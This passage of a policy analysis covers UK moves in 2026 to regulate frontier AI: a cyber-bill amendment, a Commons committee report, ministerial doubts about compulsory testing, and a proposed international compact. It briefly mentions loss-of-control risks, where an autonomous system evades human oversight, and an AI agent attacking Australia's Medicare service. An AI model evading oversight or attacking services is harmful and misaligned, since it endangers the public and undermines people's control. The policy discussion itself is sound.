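Within weeks, the government proposed narrower legislation after all. On 12 October Narayan said Britain would "legislate wherever necessary", and ministers announced that they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives hospitals and utilities as examples of these services. It lists among the risks loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. The government also wanted to find ways to identify and report near misses.

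By 11 October the White House had reversed its request to keep new models from the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. The same day, AISI published a plan for improving safety practices in the industry. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This would have reassured American companies, though AISI could not have imposed any requirements itself.

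Ministers tabled their amendment a week later, on 19 October. The Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates cybersecurity rules for operators of essential services such as energy, water, transport and health. It also extends the rules to data centres and lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. An AI developer could come under the law through such a designation. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company used an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight one, the model and its developer could both fall within the Bill's scope.

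Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let ministers decide largely for themselves when to inspect an AI company, test its products or make it test its own models, wherever in the world the company is based. Ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused. The government said the amendment would help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

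| | Government's account | Smith's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Learn from AI incidents and protect essential services | Regulate AI developers anywhere in the world |
| Main powers | Better information on incidents and near misses | Inspections, tests, orders to test, and sanctions |
| Details | Secondary legislation after consulting industry | Wide discretion for ministers, with little scrutiny |

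The two accounts are compatible, because the government was describing its purpose and Smith was describing the powers. An investigator who wants to know why an AI system shut down a hospital's records may well need to examine the model. But a later minister with a different purpose could use the same power more widely, so Washington would have to judge the law partly by the powers it grants.

The route through critical suppliers would limit that power considerably. If a hospital used an American model to summarise letters and could switch to another in an afternoon, a regulator would struggle to argue that the developer was critical. The argument would be much easier if the hospital's whole booking system depended on the model. Hospitals can depend only on models that have already been released, so this route would not give AISI the early access that Labour once planned, except perhaps to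 new versions of a model whose developer was already covered by the law.

It also would not easily cover a case like the Medicare breach in Australia, in which OpenAI's agent attacked a public service that was not an OpenAI customer. To cover such cases, ministers would have to regulate developers that supply nothing to the services they endanger. The loss-of-control incidents the government cites are often of this kind, so Smith has some reason to expect broad powers.

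The size of any fine matters to both sides. As introduced, the Bill allowed penalties for the most serious breaches of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If ministers applied that scale to AI developers, the maximum for Google's parent company would be about $16 billion, based on its 2025 revenue, though a fine that large is very unlikely. The EU's AI Act sets a lower maximum of 3% for developers of general-purpose models.

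Much of this depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers write under powers in an act. The government promised to consult industry first, so foreign developers would have a chance to object. Parliament can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them. Smith complains that the government tabled the amendment at the last stage that allowed substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity for scrutiny. A government that feared American retaliation could narrow the rules with little publicity, since it would not have to withdraw a bill.

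The government proposed to limit international sharing of information under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. This should help with Washington because it partly answers the American complaint that foreign regulators may expose companies' secrets. The Bill also covers suppliers of every kind and nationality, so USTR would find it harder to present as an attack on American AI than a law that covered only frontier models.

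Smith's strongest argument is that Britain depends on foreign AI models. No British company develops general-purpose AI at the frontier, and the country's businesses need the best foreign models to find security flaws before attackers do. She also cites the GovAI study of delayed releases, but the study attributed the delays mainly to data protection law, so it provides little evidence of what a power to investigate incidents would do.

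### The Commons committee's report

Byrne's committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," Byrne said afterwards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee also said it would assess the protections proposed for the cyber bill.

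Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat, so the government's own MPs could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it listed ten gaps in British law and practice. The first was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and the second was the lack of statutory powers for model access.

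Setting a standard before testing makes sense, because a tester needs to know what counts as a failure. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreements over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law could give testers access to models before Parliament had settled those disagreements, but a company would have good grounds to complain if testers could demand changes without a published standard.

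Four of the committee's gaps bear most directly on foreign developers, and other governments have already acted or announced plans on most of them.

| Gap in Britain | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| No legal right of access to models | In force since August 2026 | Planned, with penalties for refusal |
| No compulsory incident reporting by developers | In force for the riskiest models | Planned |
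| No power to restrict or halt a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Not announced |
| Weak controls on companies' internal use of models | Disputed, because of the research exception | Planned security controls during development |

The October amendment might partly fill the reporting gap. The other gaps the committee identified concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, open-weight models that nobody can recall, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

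The committee made an economic case for these rules. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that businesses and the public will adopt AI only if they trust it. It also wants Britain to export AI assurance, the testing and checking of AI systems. This is a good answer to ministers who see safety rules as a threat to growth. However, the estimates measure the benefit of adopting AI and don't show how much of that benefit depends on a testing law.

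The committee also supports a legal right of access because it thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Currently, when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company has the last word. A right of access would not by itself settle such a disagreement, but it would ensure that ministers had their own evidence.

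The committee recommended combining five approaches: targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. *Guardrails for growth* deals mainly with domestic measures, and the committee has asked for evidence on the convention separately, which leaves much of the problem of US opposition for later. The five approaches together would also give the US government considerably more to object to than a right of access alone.

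Governments normally reply to a select committee's report within two months, so a formal response should come by about mid-January 2027. Reynolds responded informally much sooner.

### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

Reynolds told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). The Financial Times reported that he thought a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release would be counter-productive. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the challenge would be if you were to take a regulatory, a legal step" and Britain then lost access to frontier models.

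Reynolds talked about competition between the United States and China, and does not appear to have mentioned American retaliation, tariffs or Trump. He said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He did not say who would take the models away, and how convincing his argument is depends heavily on that.

Washington showed in June and September that it could impose a cutoff, but Britain had no testing law on either occasion. Reynolds would need a reason to think such a law would make another cutoff more likely, and he seems to have offered none in the interview.

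A company could also decide not to offer a model in Britain rather than submit it for testing. This is more likely for a small developer or a minor product than for a flagship model, because British customers bring in substantial revenue and a short test with a fixed deadline would cost little by comparison. The EU's new access power did not stop its cybersecurity agency from obtaining Anthropic's Mythos 5, although Europe's market is much larger and the Commission had not yet used its legal power to demand access to a model.

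Finally, companies could keep selling in Britain but stop showing AISI their models early. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. If the legal duty began only when a model went on sale in Britain, a resentful company could refuse to cooperate before then and launch in Britain last. Parliament could reduce the risk by applying the duty before release and by keeping AISI separate from the regulator that imposes fines, as Australia plans to do.

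The officials' fear is still the clearest sign of regulatory chill in the British case, because they expect a specific loss and their minister has cited a similar one as his reason for not acting. It is unclear whether they fear the US government or the companies. Either could withhold models, and the minister has little reason to say which worries him more, since he needs good relations with both.

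Reynolds also said that no single country could pass a compulsory testing law. Australia intends to try, and the EU has already passed one as a bloc. He was right if he meant that one country's law could not make AI safe everywhere, since Britain would not control models trained in California or Hangzhou. But a testing law is meant only to let a government find out what a model can do before the country's hospitals and banks rely on it. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

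Losing access to frontier AI would seriously weaken Britain's cyber defences. In the two pilots that Narayan described in October, frontier AI helped the government find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, so a country without such tools would be defending itself with weaker ones than its attackers might have. That result is also a reason to test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their launch, but AISI needed the companies' consent each time.

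### The MI6 chief's call for testing

The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for independent evaluation before release to become the norm. This did not directly contradict Reynolds, who objected only to compulsory tests, because a norm can be voluntary. But Britain already had a voluntary norm when AISI lost access to new models in September. Twice within a month that autumn, Anthropic declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

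Support from the security services makes compulsory testing politically harder for Washington to oppose. The head of MI5, the domestic service, had warned in October that rogue actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. American officials would find it hard to describe a test of whether a model could help make such weapons as censorship or a tax. MI6 also works closely with its American counterparts, so Metreweli is unlikely to have meant her call as a challenge to Washington.

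Reynolds runs a department that covers trade as well as business and science, so the minister who would defend a testing law against an American complaint also has to consider exporters facing American tariffs. If the departments were separate, a technology minister might argue for the law and a trade minister against it, but in Britain much of that argument now takes place inside one department, where outsiders cannot see it.

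### American and company reactions

The US government does not appear to have commented publicly on the October amendment, the committee's report or the Reynolds interview. It also does not seem to have linked any of them to the digital services tax, which it was attacking during the same months. By November, USTR had not opened a Section 301 case against any British AI proposal.

The leading developers have been similarly quiet. Their representatives answered the committee's questions in October about how they work with AISI, and none seems to have publicly threatened to leave Britain or withhold a model if Parliament legislated. AISI was still testing OpenAI's tools after ministers tabled the amendment. On the public record, nobody had threatened the penalty Reynolds was responding to, though American officials and companies may have objected in private or may be waiting for the detailed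 rules.

### The Manchester Compact and the G20

Burnham is seeking an agreement with other countries instead of a British law. He told the United Nations on 22 September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. He has since proposed a Manchester Compact on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" there and then develop a "new global code".

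An international agreement would solve several problems that a national law cannot. If the main markets required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by launching elsewhere first, and no country would lose access to models by acting alone. Britain is well placed to organise one because ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Byrne's committee wants Britain to use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

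The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could block a compact. Most of the leading developers are American, so a compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct control over them. The Trump administration argued for a hands-off approach during its G20 presidency in 2026. Burnham would be asking Trump to approve internationally the kind of obligation that Reynolds thinks is too risky for Britain to impose alone.

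The United States has accepted weaker agreements. It signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which relied on voluntary cooperation, and it has since obtained voluntary commitments from six companies on audits and internal controls. A Manchester Compact built on similar commitments might therefore win American support. It could set out how early companies should provide a model, how deeply testers may examine it and how governments will protect its secrets. But a company could still refuse, as Anthropic did in September, and AISI would have no more power to require testing than it has now.

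Britain could instead start with willing countries. Australia plans compulsory assessments, the EU already has the power to demand access, and Canada, Japan and South Korea have their own reasons to want reliable test results. Together they would form a market too large for most developers to leave, which would answer much of Reynolds's objection to acting alone. But each member would still have to pass its own law, and Washington might object to the group as a form of global governance.
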